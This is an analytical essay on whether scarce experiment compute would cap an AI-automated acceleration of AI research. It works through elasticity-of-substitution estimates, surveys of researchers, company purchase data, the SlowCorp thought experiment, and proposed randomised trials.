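*L* is labour and *C* is experiment compute. Both are set to 1 today, so today's pace of research is also 1. *a* is today's elasticity of research with respect to labour, so 1% more labour raises the pace by *a*% and 1% more compute raises it by (1−*a*)%. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how the pace changes when one input grows and the other doesn't. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes. If ρ is zero, each further 1% of labour raises the pace by the same percentage. If ρ is below zero, the inputs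 are complements, and adding labour alone can't raise the pace past a ceiling. This ceiling is lower when ρ is further below zero.

The ten-day cycle in the opening section corresponds to ρ = −1, with *a* as the share of the cycle that people's work takes up. However fast the first researcher works, her cycle never falls below four days, so she can't exceed 2.5 times today's pace.

This table assumes that *a* is 0.5 and that compute stays fixed.

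| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.82 times the pace | About 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.45 times | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.77 times | About 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.16 times | 30 times | No ceiling |

Most complaints about queues or debugging are about how much a little more compute or engineering time would help now, so they are evidence about *a*. The argument over whether chips will hold back automated research is mainly about ρ, and people who have never had ten times the labour have little experience to judge it by.

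### The five researchers' guesses in the formula

The five researchers Forethought interviewed imagined having 900 times the labour, and their answers implied a pace 1.5 to 20 times as fast as usual. If *a* is 0.5, the lowest answer corresponds to a ρ of about −1.7 and the highest to about −0.07. Researcher 4's estimate of a tenfold pace for the first three years corresponds to −0.2.

Economists' estimates for other industries cover a narrower range, from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration from software alone. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that studies of other industries usually cover periods when the ratio of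 labour to capital changed only about twofold, which is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change. Another is that those studies count extra workers, not smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a separate survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median.

Researcher 4's agreement with −0.2 is not independent support for that value. Forethought chose its range partly because a ceiling below about 30 seemed implausible, and it formed that view partly by talking to AI researchers.

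The comparison also simplifies a good deal. The five were estimating how fast AI as a whole would improve while the supply of chips kept growing as usual, but the formula covers only research with a fixed supply. It counts 30 copies thinking at 30 times normal speed as equal to 900 ordinary colleagues, although adding colleagues creates duplicate work in a way that faster thinking doesn't. It leaves out the possibility that good ideas get harder to find. It also treats all research labour as interchangeable, though AI may do some research tasks superbly and others not at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates the tasks only people can do from the rest, but it leaves experiment compute for later work.

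The result also depends on *a*. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company that spends its money well will divide it among inputs in proportion to their elasticities, so its budget is evidence about *a*. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is a third and ρ is −0.2, 900 times the labour makes research only 4.2 times as fast, rather than 10 times.

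Anthropic's recent figures don't determine ρ either. Suppose again that *a* is 0.5, and that AI labour caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured. If staff output rose eightfold, as their own estimates imply, ρ is about −0.8 and research can become at most 2.4 times as fast without more chips. If staff overrated their gain and output rose only fourfold, ρ is about −0.2 and the limit is 32 times as fast.

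### Two answers from the same purchases

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate how easily compute can replace staff from what AI companies buy. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to staff. A company that can replace people with chips should buy much more compute per employee when that happens, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will buy about the same amount.

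They measured the response with σ (sigma), the percentage by which compute per employee rises when chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff. It equals 1/(1−ρ). Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Their first version used research compute as the input and gave a σ of 2.58. That is a ρ of about 0.6, and with *a* at 0.5, 900 times the labour would make research almost 300 times as fast. Their second version used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated as research compute divided by training compute, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour does not speed up research.

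The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, while wages and headcount stay the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute. This looks like a strong preference for the cheaper input. But the company's training runs have also grown 100-fold, so a test at any given fraction of their size now costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many of these tests per employee as it did before, which makes them look like something it can't do without.

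So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training run, which the purchases alone can't show. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. The only figure available on how companies divided their compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed and that only headcount varied. The estimate therefore depends on the finding that, for training runs of a given size, companies did not employ fewer people when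 staff became more expensive relative to chips. Fast-growing companies might not have reduced their headcount in any case. The true ratio could be much higher than a third, as later estimates for OpenAI suggest, without affecting the result, as long as it stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio rose or fell over the decade.

The other data are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. The analysis uses only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu repeated it in several ways, for example with DeepMind alone, and describe the results as similar every time. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version's σ fell from 2.58 to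 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements.

### Whether large experiments are the scarce input

People who doubt that chips will be a hard limit point to the past growth in compute. By 2025, AI research was using more than ten million times as much compute as when AlexNet appeared in 2012, according to Greenblatt and Lifland in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. The number of researchers grew far less. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, additional chips should have stopped being useful long ago. At a ρ of −0.4, with staff held constant, a thousandfold increase in chips makes research 4.9 times as fast, and any further increase leaves it below 5.9 times. Companies would then have had little reason to keep buying chips, but they bought more than ever, so ρ for raw compute can't be far below zero.

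Their opponents can accept all of this and still expect a hard limit, because they count experiments differently. Suppose a laboratory learns mainly from runs that use, say, 1% of the compute of its largest training run. Once that largest run has grown 100-fold, the laboratory needs 100 times the chips to run the same number of experiments. By this count the supply of experiments has hardly grown. The history of raw compute is then no evidence of what happens when labour increases a thousandfold while the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

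Forethought objects that this implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is a good objection to the claim that progress depends only on such experiments. It is weaker against the claim that progress needs both experiments and researchers, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time and could have made up for the loss. An individual laboratory may not have lost any experiments, either. If it spends 100 times as much on both its largest run and its experiments, it can run as many large tests as before.

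There is some evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common high-end Nvidia chip, to develop. He also cites research showing that several of the most important methods give different gains at small and large scale. These findings are compatible because a small experiment can be enough to invent a method but not to show that it is worth using in a large model. Scher concludes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established".

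A laboratory with abundant labour might also avoid the problem by building smaller models. If it made its final model with a hundredth of the compute, each near-frontier experiment would also need a hundredth as much. Better algorithms would have to make up for the smaller model. By a common estimate, the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, making up the difference would take about four years, or five months if the extra experiments made research ten times as fast.

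Those who expect a hard limit also cite researchers' own accounts. Researchers ask for more compute, which they would not do if they already had more than they could use. The high salaries that companies pay also show that labour is still worth having. Together, the requests and salaries rule out values of *a* close to 0 or 1. But researchers don't pay for their chips, so their requests don't show how close *a* is to 0.5. The requests also provide no evidence about ρ.

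### A company with fewer and slower staff

Greenblatt and Lifland approach ρ by imagining less labour instead of more. Their NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 research staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only a week and 800 staff, none of them better than the median at a leading company. AutomatedCorp also has the same compute, but its 200,000 staff are all as good as the best in the world and do 50 years of work in the year. It represents a company where AI has taken over the research.

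Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's results in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he thinks it should bring a similar gain, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that losing so much labour would cripple a company but gaining as much would hardly help it needs to explain why the benefits of more labour would stop at exactly today's level.

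After Greenblatt and Lifland adjust for people in a large workforce getting in one another's way, SlowCorp has about 150 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. The table leaves out differences in talent and again sets *a* at 0.5.

| ρ | SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 78 times slower | 2 times faster |
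| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 7 times faster |
| 0 | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |

The two steps match only when ρ is close to zero, so to find the symmetry convincing is already to reject strong complements.

One reply is that companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, so they should end up near the point where both are useful, and a large cut to either would then hurt more than an equally large increase would help. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where 100 times less water ruins the crop and 100 times more hardly improves it. They doubt that the argument applies here, because the amount of compute has changed so much without either input becoming useless, and because companies cannot hire employees who think 50 times as fast, whatever the salary.

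SlowCorp's few staff could not write code fast enough to use the chips they had, so they would have no reason to ask for more. Real researchers do ask for more, which suggests that their companies are not in SlowCorp's position. However, SlowCorp might find uses for its chips that need little labour, such as automatically trying thousands of settings. A company that had always had so few people would presumably have become very good at this, so it is hard to say how slow it would be. The thought experiment is a good test of whether somebody's opinions are consistent, but the tenfold and 20-fold figures are guesses.

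### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether AI progress could already accelerate by itself, without more staff or chips. That requires a loop in which better models produce more research, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models. They estimated how strongly each step responds to the one before and multiplied the three numbers. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

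They had data for two of the steps. Algorithmic efficiency and research resources had each been growing about threefold a year, so they set the return on research at 1. They put the effect of efficiency on models at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining step, from better models to more research, then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

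Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff had put their gain from AI at fourfold, which is about 9% compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because staff probably overrate their gain and because labour is only one of the things research needs. But they also think the gain per point has been rising.

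The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to adjust in the other direction. Past estimates of the return on research come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips or been possible only because of them.

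A shortage of experiment compute would weaken the loop as it went on. Suppose labour has grown 12-fold, the stock of chips has not grown, and *a* was 0.5 at the start. Adding 1% more labour would then speed up research by 0.38% if ρ is −0.2, but by only 0.08% if ρ is −1. Better models would keep adding labour, but in the second case this would barely speed up research.

### What a trial would have to vary

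In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The obvious experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run, is to randomise how many staff and chips each team gets.

A trial would have to change labour or chips by a large factor to distinguish between values of ρ. If *a* is 0.5, doubling a team's labour makes it 1.33 times as fast when ρ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast when ρ is 0. No trial with a few dozen teams could detect that difference, since research results vary far more than that by luck. A survey that asks managers about doubling has the same limitation, and would be useful mainly for estimating *a*. Cutting a team's chips to a tenth would produce a larger difference, leaving the team with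 18% of its pace if ρ is −1 and 32% if ρ is 0, but few teams would volunteer for that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the trial that uses AI labour in place of people. Agents would also make it easier to change labour by a large factor. A company could give some teams ten times as many agents as others and the same chips for experiments, as long as the agents ran on separate chips.

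A different trial would show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary. Two groups of teams would get the same total compute, but one group could use it only for small runs. The company would then test both groups' best ideas in a full-size model. If the ideas from the small-run group worked about as well as the other group's, the first of Whitfill and Wu's two versions would be closer to the truth, and abundant labour could achieve a lot with today's chips.

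Companies could also help without running a trial by publishing how they divided their compute between research and training in each year since they were founded. Those figures would replace the constant one-third share, which is the weakest number in the only direct estimate of how labour and compute combine in frontier research.

AI companies' records of past chip allocations are less useful than they look, even though companies such as OpenAI move chips between projects every month or two. Managers give more chips to the projects they think most promising, and those projects would probably do better even without the extra chips. A company could avoid this problem and lose little by drawing lots among the projects that only just make or miss the cut, because its managers are least sure how to rank those.
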